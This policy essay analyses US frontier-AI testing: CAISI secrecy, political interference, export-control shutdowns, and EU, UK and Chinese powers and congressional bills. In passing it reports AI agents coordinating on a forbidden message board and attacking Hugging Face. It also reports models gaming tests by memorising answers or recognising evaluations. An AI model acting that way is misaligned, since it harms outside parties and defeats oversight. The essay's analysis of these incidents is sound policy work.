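*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, criticizes the order for setting no public criteria for choosing partners. Liu cites a precedent from 2021, when CISA set up a group to share information about cyber threats but published no clear criteria for membership. The first members were mostly large cloud and security companies, and CISA's own advisory committee later told it to explain how others could join.

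A government can be generous with access and still test strictly. But now that CAISI publishes nothing, developers choose which of its findings the public hears about. They can make the record look better than it is even if CAISI's testers don't alter any findings.

### Pressure from politicians

The evidence of political interference is stronger, but most of it concerns CAISI's staff and publications, not its results. The White House removed one director after four days, partly because of its hostility to his former employer, Anthropic. Writing for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the administration has already retaliated against AI companies that limited the use of their technology, so the public should not simply trust it to act in good faith.

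One result, however, suggests that CAISI's testers are independent. If Anthropic's account is accurate, they judged Fable 5's original safeguards "extraordinarily strong" after the Commerce Department, to which CAISI belongs, had taken the model offline. Testers who changed their findings to suit their superiors would probably not have said so. But Anthropic had its own reasons to publicize this judgment, and CAISI no longer has the same director.

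Political pressure could bias a finding in either direction. Officials might want a disfavored company's model to look dangerous or a favored company's model to look safe. They might also play down a danger that would embarrass an administration with a hands-off policy.

Supporters of the closer relationship with the White House told the Associated Press that it could give CAISI more prominence. That is a reasonable hope, since CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision about Fable 5. But CAISI could brief the White House on its findings without White House officials supervising its evaluators.

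### Mistakes that outsiders cannot catch

A secret test can also be flawed even when everyone involved is honest. Liu objects that under the order, the NSA director helps set the classified benchmark and has the final say on which models exceed it, with no outside expert to check the work. The director must consult other officials, but they all work for the same government.

Liu describes two errors the NSA might make. It might wrongly label a model as covered, which would delay the developer and waste the government's time. Or it might miss a dangerous model, which could then reach users without the precautions it needed. Hickok (2026) points out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that employees without security clearance may never learn how their own model scored. The developer might therefore be unable to spot either error.

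Published tests show how useful outside checks can be. Readers of the 2024 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet could work out that its lead on apprentice-level hacking tasks came from a single task. When METR published its data on time horizons, outside analysts reworked them and confirmed the trend, but found that the individual figures were much less certain. Nobody outside the government can check the NSA's benchmark in this way.

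Protect Democracy makes a similar comparison with the attack on Hugging Face. About six weeks after the attack became public, OpenAI released a 37-page technical report. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, published their own analysis of about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on the forbidden message board and some 700 had taken part in the attack. Other researchers can now design tests for this kind of failure, but they can't tell whether the government's framework already includes such a test.

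### Reasons to keep some things secret

Hickok criticizes the order but accepts that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Detailed test results can be as useful to adversaries as the benchmark itself. If testers publicly reported that a model could break into a particular kind of industrial controller, attackers would know what to try before the owners had fixed the weakness.

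Published tests also become less reliable over time, because the answers can end up in a model's training data and the model may then pass by reproducing them. Even a description of a test's purpose might help a model recognize the test.

Companies may also reveal more in confidence. In August Axios reported that the framework was likely to include terms on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure. A developer that hands over an unprotected model and details of its safeguards needs to know that competitors won't see them. In a voluntary system, a company that fears publicity can decline to take part.

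But secrecy can also discourage companies from taking part. Liu argues that developers have less reason to volunteer if they can't examine what the government is testing or check that it treats their rivals the same way.

Semafor's *Reed's view* offers a milder explanation for the secrecy: the government may not have much of a method to hide yet. That may well be true of the early tests, but it isn't a reason to withhold a finished seven-page document. An immature method would benefit more than most from outside criticism.

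### What could be public

De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, published *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) the day after the White House met the companies. The paper accepts that the government may review powerful models before release and may classify some technical details. A developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer all five questions.

| Question | What the public knows | What De Mooy wants |
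|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Its cyber ability exceeds a classified threshold, and the NSA director decides | The kinds of ability that count, the standard of evidence and the procedure |
| How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out? | Access lasts up to 30 days before release to partners | A maximum period, then release unless the government invokes a stated legal power |
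| Who gets early access, and who decides? | Roughly 100 organizations had access in August; partners come from companies' customer lists | Published criteria for eligibility |
| What can a developer do about a wrong decision? | No published procedure | Written reasons and an appeal to another authority |
| What will the public be told, and when? | No published commitment | Yearly figures, summaries for Congress and prompt notice of any restriction |

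Export controls are a precedent for the first answer. For decades the government has published technical limits, such as the length of an encryption key, so that companies know which products the rules cover, while keeping its own assessment methods classified. De Mooy suggests a similar public screen for AI, based on computing power or ability, with secret tests for the models that meet its criteria. Computing power is easy to measure before training begins, but a developer can stay just below the limit or improve a model cheaply afterward. The screen should therefore be used only to select models for closer examination.

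Yearly figures could expose a review that was only a formality without revealing how the tests work. The hypothetical test used earlier flagged 128 of every 1,000 models. At that rate, the chance of flagging none of 20 models would be only about 6% (0.872²⁰ ≈ 0.06). If the government reported 20 reviews and no bad results, Congress would have good reason to ask whether developers had fixed their models beforehand or the test was too easy.

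The government could also publish an outline of its methods: how many tasks it used, how many attempts the model got, what access the testers had and how large the margin of error was. The exact tasks, working jailbreaks, unrepaired flaws and developers' trade secrets should stay private. The names of some trusted partners should probably stay private too, because anyone trying to steal an unreleased model would know whom to target. The government could publish its criteria for choosing partners without that risk.

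The government should disclose disagreements among officials. If CAISI judges a model's safeguards strong and the Commerce Department restricts the model anyway, a one-sentence notice that the testers disagreed would reveal nothing useful to a hacker. Congress would learn that the decision rested on something other than the test, and officials would find it harder to overrule the testers quietly.

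### The British example

UK AISI already works roughly this way. It published figures on how often Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 completed its simulated attacks, without releasing everything an attacker would need. In 2024 it withheld its biology findings entirely. It also published an account of its failure to contain an agent.

Britain shows that a government can publish useful results about dangerous abilities and still receive unreleased models, at least most of the time. Its testing is not fully open, however. UK AISI is part of a government department and depends on developers for early access, and much of what it learns about safeguards reaches the public through the companies' system cards.

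Delaying publication solves much of the problem with sensitive findings. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw before they disclose it. A government tester could announce its overall verdict when the model is released and publish the details after the developer has fixed the weaknesses. The tester would need a fixed deadline for publishing the details and would have to give a written reason for any extension. CAISI's pause in June had no announced end date, and five months later it was still in effect.

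### Who could check the testers?

Liu wants federally funded research and development centers to run the tests that have to stay classified. These are nonprofit institutions, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, that do research for a government sponsor. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they would not depend on money from the developers whose models they tested. Several already do secret cyber work for the Pentagon.

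The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* sets out the whole procedure:

1. The agencies named in the order write the classified benchmark.
2. A developer volunteers a model, and the Pentagon assigns it to a research center.
3. The center tests the model on a secure system and keeps full logs.
4. It reports that the model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it, or that the result is undetermined.
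5. The NSA director makes the final decision with that report in hand.

Liu puts the cost at $30–75 million in the first year, at least three times CAISI's annual appropriation, and at $20–50 million a year after that. The plan allows 20 to 30 staff years to conduct 15 to 30 evaluations annually, or roughly one staff year each. Liu calls these figures a starting point and says a formal estimate is needed.

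The plan would give the NSA a second expert opinion and protect the testers from commercial pressure. It would protect them less from political pressure, because the Pentagon would fund the centers and the NSA is part of the Pentagon. The public would still not see the findings, because the reports would be classified. Liu concedes that the centers are "not perfectly insulated" but considers them a significant improvement on the current arrangement.

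A publicly funded institute outside the Pentagon would be better placed to publish its findings. FAS has proposed a national AI laboratory for the Commerce Department, with independent status so that it could provide objective analysis. Congress could secure that independence by funding the laboratory for several years at a time and giving it a legal right to publish unclassified findings. Private assessors could also do the testing, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that with only about five frontier developers, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry.

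Someone also has to notice if the testers or their superiors break the rules. De Mooy proposes requiring the reviewing authority to notify an inspector general or Congress when it fails to report as required. If the failures continued, the program would expire unless Congress renewed it. Inspectors general are watchdogs inside federal agencies, and with the right clearance they can examine secret files that a newspaper or nonprofit can't obtain. The most direct way to detect political editing would be for them to compare a tester's original findings with the version that reached the White House.

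But presidents can remove inspectors general, and Trump dismissed more than a dozen in his first week back in office. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has more protection because it doesn't answer to the president. Hickok criticizes the order for giving the GAO no role. With access to the research centers' logs, GAO auditors could check a sample of classified evaluations every year and tell the public how many they found unsound.

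## What legal power does a government have to stop a release?

The result of a government test binds nobody unless a law or contract makes it binding, however carefully auditors check the test. Cooperation can make up for this for a while. For example, OpenAI repaired safeguards that UK AISI had broken, even though UK AISI has no power over it. But a developer can withdraw voluntary access, and it has most reason to do so when it expects a result that would spoil an expensive launch. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without a British test, and UK AISI had no power to require one.

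Rasser (2026) points out in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that creating an evaluator and giving somebody the authority to act on its findings are separate problems. A government with only an evaluator will respond to an emergency with laws written for other purposes, and one with only the authority may restrict models without good evidence. The four governments below have solved these problems to very different degrees.

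| Jurisdiction | Approval needed before release? | Power to demand access for testing? | Power to stop or withdraw a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | No | None written for AI; the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 |
| European Union | No | Yes, since August 2, 2026 | Yes, within the EU |
| United Kingdom | No | No | UK AISI has none |
| China | Yes, for public services that could influence opinion | Through a required security assessment | Yes, before launch |

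### The missing American statute

No federal statute requires a developer to get approval before releasing a general-purpose AI model. Trump's executive order disclaims any such requirement, and Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that he could not lawfully have created one alone. He would have needed either an existing statute or a new one from Congress, and the order cites no existing statute. Courts would have immediately blocked a permit system that had neither.

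*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) had reached a similar conclusion before the order. It relies mainly on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to a rule that would have pushed coal plants to cut production or subsidize cleaner energy, and held that a vague phrase in the Clean Air Act did not let the Environmental Protection Agency restructure the energy market. Since 2024, judges have also stopped deferring to an agency's own reading of its powers. Private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, so a licensing system for frontier models would almost certainly count as a major question.

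CAISI can't stop a release, because it is part of NIST. NIST's founding statute lets it develop standards and encourage voluntary commitments, but not penalize anyone who ignores them.

The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used for his 2023 order on AI, is not much more promising. Congress wrote it to secure supplies for national defense. Mark and Scher think its power to collect information might let the government require companies to report large training runs, but requiring a report doesn't stop a release. Nobody challenged Biden's use of the act in court before Trump rescinded the order, so its limits remain untested.

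### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department had no law on AI releases to use, so it shut down Fable 5 with export controls. Bloomberg published the department's letter to Anthropic four days later. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets the department tell a single company, confidentially and immediately, that it needs a license to export something.

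The letter cited two provisions. One concerns military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the department barred nearly everyone who was not a US citizen or lawful resident, and did not explain which military-intelligence uses it meant. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

Even if Fable 5 is such a technology, the department still has to show that using it amounts to an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review argues that this rule does not cover ordinary users:

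1. The rule applies only when somebody releases technology or source code.
2. In 2016, the Commerce Department explained that potential access is not a release if it doesn't reveal the underlying technology.
3. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and receives an answer, without ever seeing the model's weights, design or code.
4. The department has long treated cloud computing, which works in much the same way, as a service outside these rules.

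The government could reply that a foreign company might distill a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review responds that engineers can also, with difficulty, recover source code from a finished program, yet the rule expressly excludes finished programs.

Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor, is less dismissive in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Export rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some software for cyberattacks, so a model's answer on how to build such software might be covered. This theory would support controls on dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all foreign access, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers. Rozenshtein adds that export controls had not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software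 over the internet, so the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend them to it.

Weights are easier to fit into export law because they are the technology itself. But Anthropic keeps them on its own servers, so a control on weights would affect its foreign employees rather than ordinary users. The company might need some of those employees to fix the problem.

Critics also object to export controls as a tool, regardless of how a court might read the wording. These controls normally target a defined use, such as developing a weapon, and the Atlantic Council calls them a poor fit for taking a whole service offline for a whole class of users. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that they work only for physical goods that inspectors can track, for instance by serial number. The Commerce Department has regularly sent "is informed" letters to chip companies about particular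 customers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the breadth of the Anthropic order was unprecedented.

In defense of the order, Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* notes that export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology. If officials believed that a jailbreak would give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious choice was to stop access first and argue about the details later. This is a good reason to have an emergency power, but it doesn't show that Congress had granted this one.

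No court has settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23, eleven days after the order, and argued that the order exceeded every statute the government could rely on. Legion dropped the suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The critics seem to have the better legal argument about remote access, but the order lasted only nineteen days, and a lawsuit usually takes far longer. A government can therefore stop a release for weeks under a power that a court might eventually reject.

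### Free speech and prior approval

If Congress passed a licensing law, developers could challenge it under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, a rule that requires people to get the government's permission before they express something.

How much of an AI model counts as speech is uncertain. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms used in training, because engineers write and discuss them, but not the weights, which are instructions to a machine. They also expect courts to protect text that people produce with a model, because it is those people's own speech. The Supreme Court has not ruled on any of this, so Mark and Scher advise legislators to assume that strong protection applies.

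That would not rule out licensing. When the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, the Supreme Court required proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Courts are more tolerant of a licensing system if it includes four safeguards:

- clear standards for approving or refusing a license
- a prompt decision
- review by a court
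- a burden on the government to justify a refusal

A law that copied the administration's conduct in June would lack clear standards. Neither company could look up the standard applied to its model, whether that was what OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had to achieve before its public launch or what had made Anthropic's Fable 5 unacceptable.

The government's power also depends on what the test measures. Courts have often upheld limits on what software does, such as restrictions on code for making untraceable guns. A test of whether a model can break into a network is probably closest to these cases. A rule against giving instructions for biological weapons restricts content, so the government would need a compelling reason and would have to write the rule narrowly. Mark and Scher think it could meet that standard. They cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid training terrorist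 groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that the groups were about to attack. A rule that made release depend on a model's political opinions would be very unlikely to survive in court.

### What the European Union can demand

European Union law already lets officials act on a bad test result. On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models through its AI Office. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the office can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order a developer to correct problems or reduce risks. The Commission can also fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

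A set of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed other parts of the act in 2026. Rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, now start on December 2, 2027, and rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products start on August 2, 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the delay does not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

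Developers don't need the European Commission's approval to launch a model. But the Commission says they must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and must assess and reduce the most serious risks. The notification duty has applied since August 2025 and gives officials a chance to ask for access before the public gets the model. The Next Web reports that the Commission can demand to evaluate a model before its release in the EU, and can fine a company just for refusing a request for information.

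The Commission publicly mentioned its strongest power on September 11, after the attacks by OpenAI's agents, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

In practice, the AI Office has started more gently, sending its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, about as many as CAISI (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Lawfare cites a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

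A legal power is also of little use if officials don't know about a danger. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post. The AI Office does have a secure channel for people who work with developers to report violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

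A recall would apply only in the EU. Customers elsewhere could keep using the model, and so could anyone in Europe who had already downloaded its weights. But losing the European market would be expensive, so a developer threatened with a recall might fix the model for everyone.

### Britain's missing law and China's gate

Britain, by contrast, has a strong tester with no legal power. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government promised to seek legislation on developers of the most powerful models. It had not introduced such a bill by the end of 2025, and UK AISI still depended on developers' agreement in September 2026.

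A British law requiring companies to give UK AISI access to their models would help, but US opposition could still prevent that access. When the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from UK AISI, such a law would have forced the companies to defy one of the two governments or delay their British launches. Both companies are American and do only a small part of their business in Britain, so UK AISI might still not have gained access.

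China does have compulsory requirements that some AI services must meet before release. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services with "public opinion properties" or "capacity for social mobilization", as Carvao explains. A provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities before offering such a service to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, manages the registries.

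The Chinese rules cover services that could influence opinion or help people organize, which shows what the government is most concerned about. Trump's order instead covers models that are good at hacking. Carvao describes the Chinese system as closely tied to information control and content restrictions. A model could meet those restrictions and still help someone attack a power station. The rules also apply to public services, so they do little to control a model that a company uses only internally.

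Chinese developers have come close to matching the best American models despite compulsory review, so such a review does not necessarily ruin an AI industry. This is weaker evidence about how a review for dangerous abilities would affect the industry, because a company can train a model to avoid forbidden political topics without making it much less useful, but the skill that makes a model dangerous at hacking also makes it valuable to programmers.

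China also shows that a government can use its power over releases for purposes besides safety. A government that can refuse a service for being insecure can also refuse one for being politically inconvenient, unless a law and an independent court prevent this.

### Toothless and coercive at the same time

Critics make two apparently opposite complaints about the American testing system. One is that testing has no force, because it is voluntary and no finding can stop a release. The other is that testing has become de facto licensing, in which developers need the government's approval although no law requires it.

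The Center for American Progress makes the second complaint, arguing that the steps together amount to a licensing system even though no single step created one. The administration decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The Center regards the order against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer.

The Foundation for American Innovation, which has different politics, had called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" when Trump signed it, before either intervention. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, described the resulting approvals as "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. Companies that wanted early access to GPT-5.6 were no better off than its developer. They had no way to apply, and the list of approved organizations was secret, according to Steptoe's *The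 Weekly Inference*.

Both complaints can be true because they concern different people. CAISI's testers cannot stop a release even if they find the model dangerous, but the officials above them can stop one, or persuade the developer to wait, whatever the tests found. Developers then have more reason to please the officials than to pass the test, because a developer on good terms with the White House might release a model that tested badly, while one on bad terms might not release a model that tested well.

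The threat of a shutdown can persuade a developer to accept a delay even if the shutdown isn't very likely. OpenAI's delay lasted thirteen days and Anthropic's shutdown nineteen. Suppose each day of a sudden shutdown costs a developer five times as much as a day of delay before launch. The factor of five is invented, but cutting off customers who already rely on a model is clearly worse than launching late. If a day of delay costs 1 unit, the delay costs 13 and the shutdown 19 × 5 = 95, so the developer should accept the delay if it thinks refusing carries more than about a 14% chance of a shutdown (13 ÷ 95).

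Companies could also come under pressure to take part without any threat. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned its clients that voluntary frameworks with many participants tend to become expected standards, so a company that stays out risks its reputation. This is a milder kind of compulsion than an export order and is fairly common in other industries.

Some developers may like the arrangement. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that large companies with access to the White House can gain more from shaping its decisions than from a general law. The order doesn't limit how long a model may stay with "trusted partners", so the government and a developer could in theory keep it from everyone else indefinitely, and a small competitor would have no rule to use to challenge this.

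Making testing compulsory would address only the first complaint, and forbidding the government to intervene would address only the second. A law could address both by attaching a definite consequence to certain findings and preventing officials from restricting a model without such a finding.

### The case against a formal veto

Opponents of a veto expect it to slow releases. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned that innovation would "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley", as Carvao reports. Making the rules could also be slow. According to Mark and Scher, the White House can take up to 90 days to review a major proposed rule, public comments usually take another 30 to 60, and a final review can take up to 90 more. These steps can add up to 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule. If METR's measure of AI ability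 keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow more than fourfold in that time. Congress could shorten the procedure, but companies would then have less chance to point out mistakes.

A deadline would protect developers from an endless review, but it can also make the requirement ineffective. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that if a model may go on sale whenever the testers run out of time, the review is binding only to the extent that they have the capacity to complete it. An agency with too few staff would let models through before it had finished testing them.

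Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quoted by Encode, points out that a barrier to release does nothing about the dangers of internal use, and that it lengthens the time a company has an advanced model that outside experts can't examine. A veto over releases therefore needs to be paired with some oversight of internal use.

A veto could also favor incumbents, because a large company can employ lawyers and evaluation staff to get through a review and a start-up may not be able to. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* reports that OpenAI plans to push for mandatory evaluations, and suggests that leading companies want the state's approval partly to keep competitors out. Limiting the review to models above a high threshold of ability would exempt most small developers, but not one that built a frontier model.

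The James Madison Institute thinks any regulatory choke point will "inevitably become a tool of political power". The Center for American Progress, which wants Congress to act, sees a risk even now, for example that the administration could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democratic National Committee.

Supporters of a statute reply that officials already have this kind of influence, with no rules to restrain it. Rasser notes that the Fable 5 shutdown began with a private report from another company to a cabinet secretary, and argues that a statutory agency would be less open to capture. He goes too far in calling the risk "strictly less", because a badly written statute could be worse than none. Companies can now challenge an order on its doubtful legal basis. If Congress created a clear power to block models,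 a president who abused it would have a much stronger position in court.

The last major objection is that restricting releases may help foreign rivals. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the June restrictions as a threat to American innovation and a possible advantage for Chinese developers. If a Chinese model with the same abilities is already available, holding back an American one hurts its developer and does little for security. A reviewer should therefore compare each model with what attackers can already get, as CAISI and UK AISI did in 2024. Rasser adds that foreign customers may mind an unpredictable shutdown more than a scheduled review. A review can run alongside the developer's own safety tests, and its cost is known in advance.

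### Limits on an emergency power

Some developers have asked for some form of government veto. Days before the order against his company, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to block a model that outside testers found unacceptably risky. He also wanted protection against favoritism and arbitrary decisions, Rozenshtein reports.

The Atlantic Council proposes that the Commerce Department publish its criteria for restricting models already on the market, and that Congress then write them into law. The rules would define which abilities trigger a review and what separates a flaw the developer can patch from a national-security emergency. They would also set out the notice a company gets and its right to appeal. Some technical details could stay classified.

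To take a model offline, the government would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to the House and Senate commerce and intelligence committees within 48 hours. An emergency order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence. CAISI would conduct the safety reviews, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau could restrict a model only based on a written finding from CAISI.

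This last rule might have changed the outcome in June. If CAISI's researchers had given their reportedly favorable opinion of Fable 5's original safeguards before the order, the department would have had no finding to act on. Under the 48-hour rule, Congress would have had the government's evidence by June 14. The 30-day limit would not have brought Fable 5 back sooner, because it returned after nineteen days, but Anthropic could have negotiated knowing the order would expire.

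Requiring proof of "broad, ongoing harm" would be a mistake. It would protect companies from government action based on vague fears, but it would also stop the government from acting on a model that could clearly do great damage but had not yet done any. Preventing such damage is the main reason to test before release. A better standard would require strong evidence that serious harm is likely and a written explanation of why a milder measure would not be enough.

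If a company can lose its product because of something it told CAISI, it will tell CAISI less. The Atlantic Council recognizes this problem and says that the thresholds for a review should not depend on what companies volunteer. A duty to share test results would also help, since a company could then no longer protect itself by staying silent.

Rasser would give the government more choices than allowing or banning a model:

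| Problem | Response |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help to people who misuse the model | Narrower access, conditions on use and better record-keeping |
| A high-risk ability behind safeguards that people can bypass | Temporary restrictions until the developer fixes the problem |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

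In an emergency, Rasser's proposed agency would have 72 hours to check a specific claim. It could then order a temporary restriction, but would have to justify it in writing within 30 days. Three days is too short for a full evaluation, but it should be enough to reproduce a reported jailbreak if the agency has already tested the model.

These steps would still leave room for disagreement. Anthropic would have put Amazon's discovery in the first row of the table, and the Commerce Department evidently put it in the last. An agency could resolve such a dispute only if it had already decided how much a jailbreak must add to an attacker's abilities to count as an emergency.

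## Which proposals would meet the requirements?

By December 2026, members of Congress had written several bills that would create a legal basis for testing AI models. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider three of them serious: the SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation system for advanced models, and would let the government block a dangerous one.

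None of these proposals has passed. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah.

### What each proposal would do

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain ability and require human oversight of their development. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

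Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. It would require approval before an advanced model is released, but independent organizations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues call it a full licensing system that would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.

The FRONTIER Act also relies on outside testers but has no binding federal safety standards. Trahan wrote the original with Jay Obernolte, a Republican, who has not joined the revised version. The revised version also provides for corrective orders. The July text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to retain a licensed "independent verification organization". The verifier would assess the company's safety measures at least every six months, including those for models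 it uses only internally.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine each developer periodically. To block a model, the government would have to convince a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic told Politico that the bill contained "sensible policies" it had advocated since June.

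Senator Mark Warner's bill would have required access to a model 45 days before release, but it failed to advance on September 29. The White House reached its own agreement with developers the same day. Its Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

In the table, a dash marks a point that neither Hashim and colleagues' comparison nor Bot Mutiny's account of the Anthropic draft covers.

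| Design | Who tests | When | With what access | Who can stop a release | On what standard | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators | Before internal use and before release | Evaluators work inside the company | Commerce Secretary | Government safety standards; unacceptable danger | Sponsors promise more transparency |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Before release | – | The regulator, by withholding approval | – | – |
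| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Licensed private verifiers | At least every six months | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | Imminent catastrophic risk | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered private evaluators | Periodically | – | A court, at the government's request | Imminent risk of great harm | – |
| White House accord | Auditors hired by developers | Developers must hire them by December 31 | – | Nobody gains a new legal power | – | – |

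Other bills deal with parts of the problem. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory testing by the Energy Department before a powerful model goes on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The requirement on developers would complement any of the larger bills, since a company needs that ability to carry out an order to stop a model.

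### Private verifiers or government staff?

The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* favors private verifiers. It argues that Congress can't simply pay CAISI to run the tests, because adequate tests don't exist yet. Researchers can learn a lot by attacking a model, but they can't say when they have tested enough to call it safe. Much of the best independent work comes from a few small groups, such as METR and Apollo Research, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate. A licensed industry would have a right to access and could attract investors and skilled people. Fathom, which also supports the FRONTIER Act, likes that the act would let competing verifiers improve their methods instead of fixing one method in law.

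Competition will improve the tests only if verifiers gain business by finding more problems. Under the July text, each developer hires its own verifier, so a verifier might instead gain business by being quick and undemanding. Anthropic's draft has a similar weakness. It would let a developer pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the results, but the developer could still choose a different evaluator the next year if it disliked those results.

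The FRONTIER Act has some protection against lenient verifiers. To get a license, a verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry. It must send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't have it softened first. The regulator must revoke the license if models the verifier approved turn out to lack adequate protection, unless the developer ignored the verifier's warning about the problem. Losing its license would probably ruin a verifier, but the regulator would usually find out about a lenient one only after something had gone wrong. It would be safer for the regulator to choose the verifier and bill the developer.

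Officials could also misuse the power to judge who is independent. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much work on AI risk. An administration could cite such ties to refuse licenses to testers whose findings it dislikes. The July text would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on the verifiers' independence from the industry, but not on their independence from politicians.

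Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would pay evaluators' salaries, so no developer could threaten their income. Hiring enough of them would be difficult. At the Institute for Progress's rate of $454,000 per employee, ten evaluators at each of the five developers that have agreements with CAISI would cost about $23 million a year. That is more than twice CAISI's appropriation, and it doesn't cover building new tests or examining Chinese models. Without the money, the bill would produce an agency with strong powers but too few people to use them well.

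### What Boeing's 737 MAX shows about delegation

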